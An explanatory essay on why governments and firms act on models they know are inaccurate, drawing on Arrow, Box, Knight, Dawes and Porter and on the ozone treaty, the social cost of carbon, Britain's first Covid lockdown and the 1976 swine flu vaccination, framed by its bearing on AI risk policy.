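# Acting on models known to be wrong, and what it means for AI risk policy

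## What does it mean to act on a model known to be wrong?

A model is a simplified representation of part of the world that people use to predict what will happen or choose what to do. Governments, regulators and firms often make high-stakes decisions using models they know are inaccurate. The economist Kenneth Arrow encountered an unusually clear case of this as a weather officer in the US Army during the Second World War.

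Some of Arrow's colleagues had to forecast the weather for the month ahead. Statisticians in the group checked the forecasts and found they did no better than chance. The forecasters accepted this and asked their superiors to let them stop. Syll (2014), in *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time*, quotes the reply as Arrow remembered it: the Commanding General knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes."

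*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), by Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock in Cato Unbound, embellishes the story by having Arrow himself discover that the forecasts are worthless and warn his superiors. Arrow claimed neither in his own version, and he gave the wording of the reply only approximately. The general had to plan on some assumption about the weather, so whether he was foolish to use the forecasts depends on what he would have used instead. The average weather for that month in past years would have taken almost no effort to use and would probably have worked at least as well. A staff officer's hunch might have been worse.

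### Wrong numbers and wrong form

Suppose a driver has to catch a plane at an airport 60 miles away. Her model divides distance by speed, and she assumes a speed of 60 miles an hour, so she predicts a one-hour drive. But if traffic moves at 50 miles an hour, the drive takes 72 minutes. This is called parameter error, because the model has the right form but a wrong number. Once she corrects the number, her forecast is good.

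Suppose the road also has a drawbridge that holds up traffic for half an hour every second day. The formula doesn't account for this delay. This is structural error, which means that the model has the wrong form or leaves out something that matters, and more data can hide it. If traffic is back at 60 miles an hour and the driver times her trips for a month, she will find an average of 75 minutes and calculate a speed of 48 miles an hour. Her model will then fit the average exactly, but if she allows 75 minutes for each trip, she will arrive 15 minutes late on half of all days.

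Structural error can also be harmless, as in an example from Arrow's own war work. At an army research facility in Asheville, North Carolina, he studied how aircraft could use the wind to shorten a flight. In a 1995 interview quoted by Conversable Economist, he recalled that all the existing literature treated the earth as flat. He said that might do for a flight of a hundred miles, but planes were already crossing from Newfoundland to Scotland, so he reworked the mathematics for a sphere. The military did not act on the idea at the time. It became standard practice on North Atlantic routes after the war, according to the historians Till Düppe and E. Roy Weintraub, whose account appears in Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* (2018). The flat-earth assumption was equally false for short flights, but it wasted fuel only on the ocean crossing.

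### "All models are wrong"

People who defend an inaccurate model usually quote the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong, but some are useful. Rick Wicklin traced the remark's history in SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), finding the first half in a 1976 paper and the whole in an April 1978 conference talk. Many people cite a textbook that Box wrote with Norman Draper in 1987.

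In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) considered when to stop adding detail to a model. He imagined a statistician who assumes that the errors in some data follow a bell curve. A critic objects that extreme errors may be more common than that, so the statistician adds a term for them. The critic could then object that the errors might be lopsided, or that each might resemble the one before, and every objection calls for another term. "This road is endless," Box wrote, and no added term makes the model true. His example of a false model worth having was the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often close, and its form reflects a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought the only question of interest about such a model was whether it was "illuminating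 and useful".

He did not think that all errors were equally forgivable. In the 1976 paper he told scientists to watch for what is "importantly wrong", and in the later one he gave a way to think about importance. Let β₀ be the value of some feature of the world that the model builder took for granted, and β its real value. Then, roughly,

error in the answer ≈ (β − β₀) × γ

where γ is the rate at which the answer changes as β changes. A large mistake does little damage if γ is small, and a small mistake can ruin the answer if γ is large. Box's illustration comes from two families of statistical test, both of which rest on the bell curve. Bartlett's test, which compares how widely several groups of data are spread, can go badly astray when the data depart from that curve even slightly. The corresponding tests for comparing averages hardly suffer.

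Box worried most about errors that seriously mislead and that the usual checks are unlikely to reveal. A fitting procedure picks whatever numbers make the leftover errors look most like random noise, even when the form of the model is wrong, so it tends to hide the fault. The driver's 48 miles an hour is a fault of this sort. Box also cited a published analysis that ignored the tendency of successive observations to resemble each other, which made its measures of statistical significance about ten times too large.

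So Box's remark doesn't defend any particular model. It doesn't identify which models are useful, and a fault that all models share is no reason to reject or excuse any one of them. People use the remark as an excuse anyway. *Right, Wrong, & Relevant*, an essay from the military affairs site The Strategy Bridge, describes how speakers cite "all models are wrong" to excuse their own model's faults and "some are useful" to justify using it, while nobody examines the model. Some statisticians reject the remark altogether. Mark van der Laan called it "complete nonsense", according to a critic of his in Amstat News (2015). That seems too harsh a judgement of what Box wrote, though perhaps not of how others have used it.

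### Unknown odds and deep uncertainty

Box could be relaxed about false models because he expected to test them. His model builder proposes a tentative model, analyses the data as if it were true, looks for what it failed to explain, and repeats the process. The army's forecasters also had a new test every month. Many policy decisions can't be tested this way, and economists and policy analysts have separate names for the kinds of ignorance that result.

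Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases with measurable probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases without them. A probability may come from calculation, as with a fair die, or from counting, as with fires in buildings. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so he can treat breakage as a fixed cost, like wages. Uncertainty arises when nobody can count, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that it belongs to no group of similar cases. Knight thought most business decisions, and most decisions in life, were like this.

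But people sometimes have to bet without knowing the odds. Knight imagined an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls to every black one, while another knows only that the urn holds both colours. Knight observed that if the second man has to bet, he must act as though the chances were equal. Knight even held that, for a single decision taken on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. It does make a difference when someone can pool many cases, as an insurer does, because measurable losses then add up to a predictable cost, while unmeasurable ones even out only a little.

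Knight's second man at least knows what sort of game he is in. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, described a worse position, which they called deep uncertainty. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces at work relate to each other;
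- the probabilities to attach to the main variables in it;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

In the urn example, this would mean that the bettors cannot agree on whether somebody is swapping the balls between draws, or on whether red wins. The definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, which matters in politics, where each side may be sure of its own model. It also covers values, which matter because two ministries can share a forecast and still want opposite policies. A shorter definition in RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* leaves values out. Lempert and colleagues expected the future to surprise planners, and therefore warned that a policy tuned to one best guess may fail.

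### The argument for using wrong models

The general case for acting on inaccurate models has four steps.

1. A choice is unavoidable. To delay is to choose the present course for a while longer, with whatever consequences that has.
2. Every basis for choosing is an inexact model. Someone who relies on intuition, habit or precedent still assumes something about what leads to what. These unstated assumptions form an implicit model, and it too is a simplification.
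3. Inaccuracy alone is therefore no reason to discard a model. Anyone who applied that test evenly would have to discard every other basis for choosing as well.
4. What counts is whether the model leads to better choices than the available alternatives would.

Almost everyone accepts that delay is a choice, but people disagree about how much follows from that. *The practical value of flawed models*, a forum essay from the dispute over the AI 2027 forecast, makes the typical argument that people who refuse to act on a bad model fall back on an implicit one, often something like "staying in your current job is usually the right move". That is true, and the essay adds that such a rule may work well in ordinary times and badly in a great upheaval. But waiting, unlike many other choices, can bring in information before anyone does something irreversible. A person can therefore fully accept that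 delay is a choice and still decide to wait, as long as they don't assume that waiting has no downside.

People are more likely to resist the claim that intuition is a model. Box supported it with a case from the 1950s, when firms began forecasting sales with exponential smoothing, a rule of thumb that had no stated model behind it. Statisticians later realised that the rule was the best possible one if sales followed a particular mathematical pattern, so its users had been assuming that pattern without knowing it. Knight went further, arguing that to act at all, people must judge the present situation, what would happen if they did nothing, and what their action will change, and that they do none of this accurately.

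The objection is that the word "model" hides differences between the things it covers. A new simulation may be untested, while a rule that a trade has followed for decades has held up through many trials. People can also trust numbers more than they should, even when they would dismiss an equally good hunch. But an explicit model is open to criticism. Box thought it "healthier to bring such beliefs into the light of day", where others can compare them with reality and change them. Both points seem right, and they support opposite sides, so the second step cannot settle whether a formal model or an experienced official deserves more trust.

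Anyone who accepts the first two steps can hardly reject the third, but the word "alone" is an important qualification. How inaccurate a model is can still be a good reason to drop it. Forecasts that do no better than chance, for example, are inaccurate enough to drop unless they serve some purpose other than prediction.

Most of the disagreement concerns the comparison in the last step. When many outcomes are known, people can make that comparison directly. Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts on politics and economics and compared them with what happened. He and Gardner report in Cato Unbound that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a crude rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. So on questions like these, an explicit model with obvious faults was a better guide than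 experts' implicit models. Because even sophisticated algorithms tend "to work well until they don't", Gardner and Tetlock were careful not to make too much of this result.

Nobody can run such a contest for a decision that comes up only once, so whether a model "leads to better choices" becomes a matter of judgement. People also disagree about which alternatives to compare. Lempert and colleagues would include plans that do tolerably well under many different models, so that the choice doesn't depend on any one of them. The comparison should also cover the model's side effects. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty the usual prediction-based advice can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. If he is right, a government can be worse off with a forecast than without one.

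The risk from advanced AI is a hard case for this argument because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to test a model against, and the parties disagree about the right model, the odds and the value of the outcomes. Waiting for better models may not help, since they take time to build and test, and there is barely enough time for that if the most alarming forecasts are right.

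## Which major decisions were made this way?

Governments have often acted without a tested model or even an agreed one. Four cases are well documented: the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, the official US estimate of the damage done by carbon dioxide, Britain's first Covid lockdown, and a mass vaccination in the US against a flu pandemic that did not occur.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before something removes it. Ozone screens out ultraviolet radiation that causes cancer and harms crops and fisheries.

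By the time governments met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists had used computer models to turn this hypothesis into forecasts. Albritton's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* sets out what scientists told the negotiators. If CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. If governments froze emissions, the average loss would be no more than about 2%, but it would reach 4% at the latitude of New York and as much as 7% at the latitude of Oslo. Because most of these gases last about a century in the air, a limited cut now would do more good than a drastic one later.

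The negotiators knew that the models were poor. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the models gave different and sometimes contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s, which no model had predicted. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their computers rejected any reading so far below what the models allowed.

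Albritton says that scientists left this "ozone hole", often assumed to be the argument for the treaty, out of their case because they had not yet agreed on its cause. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* nonetheless calls the losses a "vivid backdrop" to the talks, and it is hard to believe that the delegates ignored them.

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as printed by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1990), froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halved it in two steps. It also required the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. A two-thirds majority could call off the second cut.

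The parties soon had reason to speed up the cuts. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were the cause. The models had predicted too little damage. The parties brought the cuts forward in London and again in Copenhagen. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the London decision, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records the Copenhagen one.

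| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs, as a share of 1986 consumption |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996, except for agreed essential uses |

Benedick says that substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than anyone had predicted. He helped create the treaty, so he is not a neutral witness, but the ozone layer does seem to be healing. The 2022 international assessment, which the US atmospheric agency NOAA helped produce, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), although its size varies a lot from year to year.

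### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

The ozone negotiators learned within months which way their models were wrong. Economists who estimate the damage from carbon dioxide can't expect their models to be corrected that quickly, because most of the damage is decades away.

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does for as long as it affects the climate. US agencies have used it to weigh new rules. If a fuel standard prevents a million tonnes of emissions and the social cost is $50 a tonne, the agency counts $50 million among the benefits.

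When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel-economy standards for light trucks in 2006, it assigned no value to the carbon dioxide emissions they would avoid, saying that published estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. The judges accepted that the estimates covered a range, but said the value was "certainly not zero". By declining to choose a number, the agency had in effect used zero, which the evidence before the court did not support.

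In 2010 a working group of US federal agencies used three economic models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, to produce an official estimate of the damage caused by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In all three, economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a warmer climate reduces later output. Analysts run each model once as it stands and once with a little extra carbon dioxide, convert the difference in future output into today's money, and divide by the number of extra tonnes.

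In *Climate Change Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2013) wrote that such models tell policymakers "very little" and called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He objected partly to the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the analyst marks down future losses. He argued that the choice of rate is arbitrary and has a huge effect on the result. The effect is easy to check. At a rate of 2%, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as little more than a dollar.

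He was just as hard on the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost output. He called the models' treatment of damage "completely ad hoc", with no basis in theory or data. In the 2016 version of DICE, for example, a warming of T degrees Celsius removes this share of output:

loss = 0.00236 × T²

That makes 2.1% at three degrees and 8.5% at six. But suppose that the loss really rises with the fourth power of temperature, and happens to agree with DICE at three degrees. At six degrees it would then be 34%. At 1.4 degrees, which is roughly the warming so far, the two curves differ by less than 0.4% of output, and an ordinary recession would swamp that. So the data cannot yet say which curve is right, and the choice between them matters most for the hottest futures. (Martin Weitzman, another economist, argued that a small chance of extreme losses could dominate the whole calculation.)

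Pindyck wrote that the damage functions in PAGE and FUND are "more complex but equally arbitrary". The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, quoted the passage with approval in its own attack on the federal figures.

Those figures have changed a lot. The working group's central estimate in 2010 was $21 a tonne. The first Trump administration cut the figure it inherited to less than $10, mainly by counting only damage inside the United States and using higher discount rates. In 2021 the Biden administration returned to the earlier method, which by then gave $51. In December 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency replaced the three models with newer work, lowered its central discount rate to 2%, and arrived at $190. Some of the changes came from better research, but much of the variation came from choices that research can't settle, such as how much to care about people in other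 countries or in the next century.

In January 2025 President Trump issued an order that dissolved the working group and withdrew its estimates. In it he argued that the calculation had a weak basis in science, a criticism much like Pindyck's. That May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly required one.

Yet Pindyck did not conclude that governments should ignore the damage. Some of his critics had replied that policymakers need some kind of model, and that analysts can make up for their ignorance by assigning probabilities to the possible values of each doubtful input and running the model many times. Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, said that this "would buy us nothing" and recommended a simpler, more transparent way of designing climate policy. He seems to be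 right that the official numbers had little basis. The judges were also right that leaving the number out amounts to using zero, and an agency that now gives emissions no value is doing what the highway regulator did in 2006.

### Report 9 and the first British lockdown

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, its ninth report on the new coronavirus, which soon became known as Report 9. The team had adapted a simulation it had built for influenza, in which individual people catch and pass on a virus at home, at school, at work and elsewhere.

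It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything and each early case infected 2.4 others on average, or 550,000 if each infected 2.6. Milder measures, meant to slow the epidemic without stopping it, would roughly halve the deaths but still leave hospitals overwhelmed. Stricter combinations, which the government would switch on whenever intensive-care cases passed a set level, would cut deaths over two years to between 12,000 and 120,000 at the higher infection rate, depending on which measures the government chose and how soon it triggered them.

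The modellers did not consider their inputs reliable. *Chapter 5* of the UK's official technical report on the pandemic says the early modelling drew on "sparse, messy evidence". The largest estimates came from assuming that people would go on meeting each other as usual while hundreds of thousands died, which the modellers thought unlikely. The simulation counted infections, hospital beds and deaths, but not lost schooling, lost income or loneliness, so it could not show whether a lockdown would do more good than harm.

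Critics also complained that the code was not public at first. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, later provided the files that reproduce the report's tables. These files earned a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person reruns the code behind a paper. The certificate confirms that the program produces the published numbers, but not that the assumptions were sound.

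A different modelling study gives some idea of how much the exact numbers mattered. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand* summarises the study, which projected 350,000 UK deaths with no measures and 50,000 under the strictest lockdown. Report 9 projected about 160,000 more deaths without measures. But a minister who believed either study would have expected a catastrophe without strong measures and a much smaller one with them.

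According to the government's page for Report 9, the report's modelling informed policy in the UK and other countries. It was not the only reason for the UK's lockdown, although it is often described that way. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the government's committee of modellers, told the UK's public inquiry that his group was already clear in late February that the health service would be overwhelmed. The inquiry's lawyer asked him why they had not "just" said so, according to Laura Oliver's account of the hearing for openDemocracy. The official minutes for 25 February had recorded only a need for some worst-case planning. The government issued voluntary advice on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

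The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, reported for the British Medical Association that the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called the response "too little too late". The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* says that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It adds that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if ministers had brought in restrictions even sooner.

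Some of the delay came from missing data. According to Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, containment had failed by 12 March, but the scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. More testing might have told them, but better equations would not have.

The figure of 23,000 itself comes from modelling by Ferguson's team. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two persistent critics of the lockdowns, accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about the figure's precision, because nobody can observe an England that locked down on 16 March. But the claim that delay caused deaths in the first wave depends much less on modelling. In a week, an epidemic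 grows about 2.6-fold if it doubles every five days and fivefold if it doubles every three, so the extra week would have been harmless only under odd assumptions.

The same caution applies to estimates of how many lives the lockdown saved. In June 2020, when over 40,000 people in the UK had died, Pulse's *Lockdown stopped 470k Covid-19 deaths in UK, say researchers* reported an Imperial estimate that the measures had prevented 470,000 deaths. The two figures add up to almost exactly what Report 9 had forecast. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same institution made both estimates and both assume that, without the measures, people would have taken no precautions of their own.

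### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 several soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, who later co-wrote the official study of the affair, told WNYC Studios that government laboratories identified a swine flu virus of the same type as the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. That pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans.

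Officials relied on an implicit model, a chain of reasoning rather than a simulation. A new strain was passing from person to person and most people had no immunity to it, so it might cause a pandemic the next winter, perhaps one as deadly as that of 1918. Each step was plausible, but nobody had good evidence on how likely the whole chain was. The virus had killed one person and had not spread beyond the base.

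They also had little time. Once the vaccine was made, immunising most of the country would take at least three months, since each person needs two weeks to develop protection. One option was to make the vaccine, store it and see whether the virus came back. Scientists at a meeting in March thought this too dangerous, because flu could spread round the world faster than nurses could give injections.

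Officials also had reputations to protect. According to Gina Kolata's *Flu*, a colleague privately warned David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, that if a pandemic killed people, the public would hear that officials had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Vaccinating everyone seemed to carry no comparable risk of scandal if the pandemic never came.

In 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population against swine flu. By the end of the year 40 million of about 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, according to a 2009 interview with Fineberg, *Swine flu of 1976*. The pandemic never came. Some of the people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an illness that often causes paralysis and sometimes kills, and in December the government stopped the programme. The usual estimate is about one extra case for every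 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 400 extra cases in total.

The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) described legal trouble, delays and a steady loss of public trust. They thought it was reasonable for officials to worry, but their more important criticism was that officials decided too much at once. Officials had to order the vaccine in March, but they could have put off deciding whether to inject it until autumn, when they would know whether anyone else had caught the virus.

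Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, similarly said that when the science is very limited, the department should set points at which it will formally reconsider the programme. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme several times in 1976, and Neustadt and Fineberg granted that he was partly right. But nobody had decided in advance which findings would be enough to halt the programme, and it became harder to stop as preparations went on.

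### Good decisions and good results

Benedick told the Senate that the ozone negotiators' prudence "was vindicated" when the models turned out to have underestimated the losses. The underestimate proves that the treaty was needed, but not that signing it was prudent, because the delegates didn't know about it in September 1987. They did know of a plausible mechanism for ozone loss, they knew that the gases would stay in the air for a century, and they could tighten or relax the treaty later. If the Antarctic hole had turned out to be natural and the models had overestimated the losses, industry would have paid for some unneeded substitutes, but the decision to sign would have been just as sensible.

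The bad result of the 1976 swine flu vaccination does not show that it was a bad bet. Even a 1% chance of another pandemic like 1918's meant several thousand deaths on average, against a few hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, most of which were not fatal. But by October the country had gone months without a further outbreak, which weakened the main reason for the plan, and officials went ahead although nobody had worked out whether the chance was still 1% or a tiny fraction of that. If the virus had returned that winter, the plan would probably have been remembered as a public health triumph despite this flaw.

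In the other two cases, nobody can yet measure the result directly. Researchers need another model to estimate how many lives Britain's lockdown saved and how many were lost because of the delay. Most of the damage from today's carbon dioxide will come after the people who set its price have retired.

The four cases are also not a representative sample, because they were chosen for being famous, and decisions usually become famous by going very well or very badly. Regulators who set capital requirements for banks or license nuclear plants also depend on doubtful models, but historians never study most of their decisions. The four cases are good evidence that governments knowingly act on faulty models, including for some of their largest decisions. Learning how often this works would require a list of such decisions compiled before anyone knew their outcomes.

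## Why are such models used at all?

A faulty model can still be more accurate than the person who would otherwise make the decision. Most of the evidence comes from psychology, where researchers have compared simple formulas with the judgments of trained professionals since the 1950s. But officials also use models for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

### Crude formulas and trained judges

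The formulas in these studies combine a few facts about a person. To predict how well a graduate student will do, for instance, a statistician might multiply her exam score, her undergraduate grades and the selectivity of her college each by a weight, then add the results. The statistician normally chooses the weights that best fit data on past students. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked how much the weights matter.

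Dawes and a colleague took the data from five earlier studies and built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each study. They put all the variables on a common scale and fixed only the direction of each variable's effect in advance, so better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one.

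| What the judges had to predict | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors would diagnose a patient as psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
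| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In every study, the random formulas did at least as well as the average judge, and equal weights did better than the judge. (The figure of 0.19, for a university admissions committee, is based on only 23 students.) In the ellipse experiment, a formula that merely added the measurements came very close to the true rule, even though it had the wrong form, since the true rule multiplied them together in pairs.

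Random weights work because formulas with quite different weights rank people in much the same order. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. In Box's terms, γ is small, meaning that the answer hardly changes when the weights change.

Fitted weights did better than equal weights for the psychiatric patients but worse for the students. Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable with fewer than perhaps 15 or 20 cases for each variable. The patient study had 78 cases for each variable (861 people and 11 variables), while the study of first-year grades had nine (90 students and 10 variables).

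Dawes still thought experts were needed to identify which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, which they do well, but he thought they were bad at combining the facts. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features, and rated the severity of each case. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

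A model that only subtracts one number from another can sometimes predict well. Harford (2026) retells an example in *The surprising power of simple predictions* in which couples counted how often they had sex and how often they argued. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

Larger reviews agree that formal methods predict better than human judgment, although the advantage is modest. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, looked at 136 studies and found the formal method "almost invariably equal to or superior". In 2000 Grove and four colleagues put the results of such studies on a common scale in a meta-analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average the formulas were about 10% more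 accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

Medical diagnosis seems to be an exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formal rules were rarely superior to doctors' own judgement, and that missing fewer cases generally meant raising more false alarms. Even so, a rule that only matches doctors' judgement can be the better choice, because it is usually cheaper than a specialist.

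These studies are far removed from decisions about a pandemic or a new technology. Universities admit students every year and soon see their grades, so they eventually find out if a formula is bad. Dawes considered the objection that his outcomes were all short-term. He replied that the distant future is harder for everybody to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should deteriorate faster than people. That is a fair reply about students' careers, but he was explicitly discussing individuals rather than events that affect everyone at once.

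A better argument for extending Dawes's result is that equal weights require no data on past outcomes, and Dawes recommended them for cases where nobody can measure the outcome at all. But people must still know which variables matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, because a formula with the wrong sign is worse than none. Everyone agrees that good grades count in an applicant's favour, but strategists have argued for decades over whether larger nuclear arsenals make nuclear war more or less likely.

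### Reasons that an outsider can check

An experienced official may judge better than any formula and still be unable to rely on her own judgement, because people outside the office have no reason to trust it. The historian Theodore Porter (1995) argued in *Trust in Numbers* that this explains much of the official demand for quantification, which is strongest where elites are weak, private negotiation is suspect and trust is scarce.

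One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority, so it had little need of standard methods. Around 1940, railways and utility companies began to oppose its projects and dispute its figures. Its engineers could no longer rely on trust, so they needed a method that a hostile expert could repeat. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, describes modern cost-benefit analysis as a product of agencies in this position, and says that engineers practised it before economists did.

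The US government has since made the practice a general requirement. The Flood Control Act of 1936 had already made federal support for flood works depend on their benefits exceeding their costs. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and in 1993 President Clinton replaced that order with one that also told them to make the analysis public. The appeals court could reject the highway regulator's use of zero as the value of cutting carbon dioxide emissions in 2008 because the agency had set out its reasoning.

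This kind of openness can reduce accuracy somewhat. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview by Porter and Florin, Porter says that experts facing sceptical outsiders often give up subtler analysis they would otherwise have done with a clear conscience. He calls the result a "straitjacket of inflexible rules". People accept it because a rule nobody can bend also prevents favouritism.

In practice, agencies bend the rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, says the Corps mixed objective and subjective considerations because it had to look impartial while respecting the habits of Congress. The Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, each produced analyses that favoured its own interests. But the railways could at least find the assumptions they objected to. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an annotated reading list, similarly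 argues that even if formulas for predicting whether an offender is dangerous are no fairer or more accurate than judges, they are public, so voters can control them and researchers can improve them.

### One number for everybody

Sometimes many people have to work from the same figure, whether or not it is right. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives Congress an estimate, called a score, of what a bill would do to the federal budget. In March 2010, it and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the health-care legislation known as Obamacare would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In March 2017, they estimated that a bill to repeal part of it would save $337 billion. They warned that the 2017 estimates were uncertain but gave no range.

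In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), the economist Charles Manski calls such scores "conventional certitudes", predictions that people generally accept as true but that may not be. Both parties use the scores, and journalists mostly report them as fact. Manski cites another economist, Alan Auerbach, who wrote that for tax changes, an honest estimate could often be twice or half the published one.

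Even that may understate the problem, because a score is the difference between two larger numbers. Suppose a bill is estimated to add $900 billion of spending and raise $1,038 billion, for a net saving of $138 billion. If spending turns out 16% higher than estimated, the bill slightly increases the deficit.

A CBO employee defended single figures to Manski by saying that scores feed into the federal accounts, and all accounts use single figures. Manski partly accepts this. The census, for example, miscounts people, but Congress can't give a state between 11 and 13 seats in the House of Representatives, so it has to agree on one population figure. But he objects to presenting the agreed figure as if it had no error. He suggests that the CBO could also publish a low and a high score, with a one-in-ten chance that the result falls below the low score and the same chance that it falls above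 the high one.

His deeper objection is that false certainty rules out some sensible choices. A government that acts as if it already knows the effects of different policies has no reason to pay for a trial, or to divide its money between two policies in case one fails.

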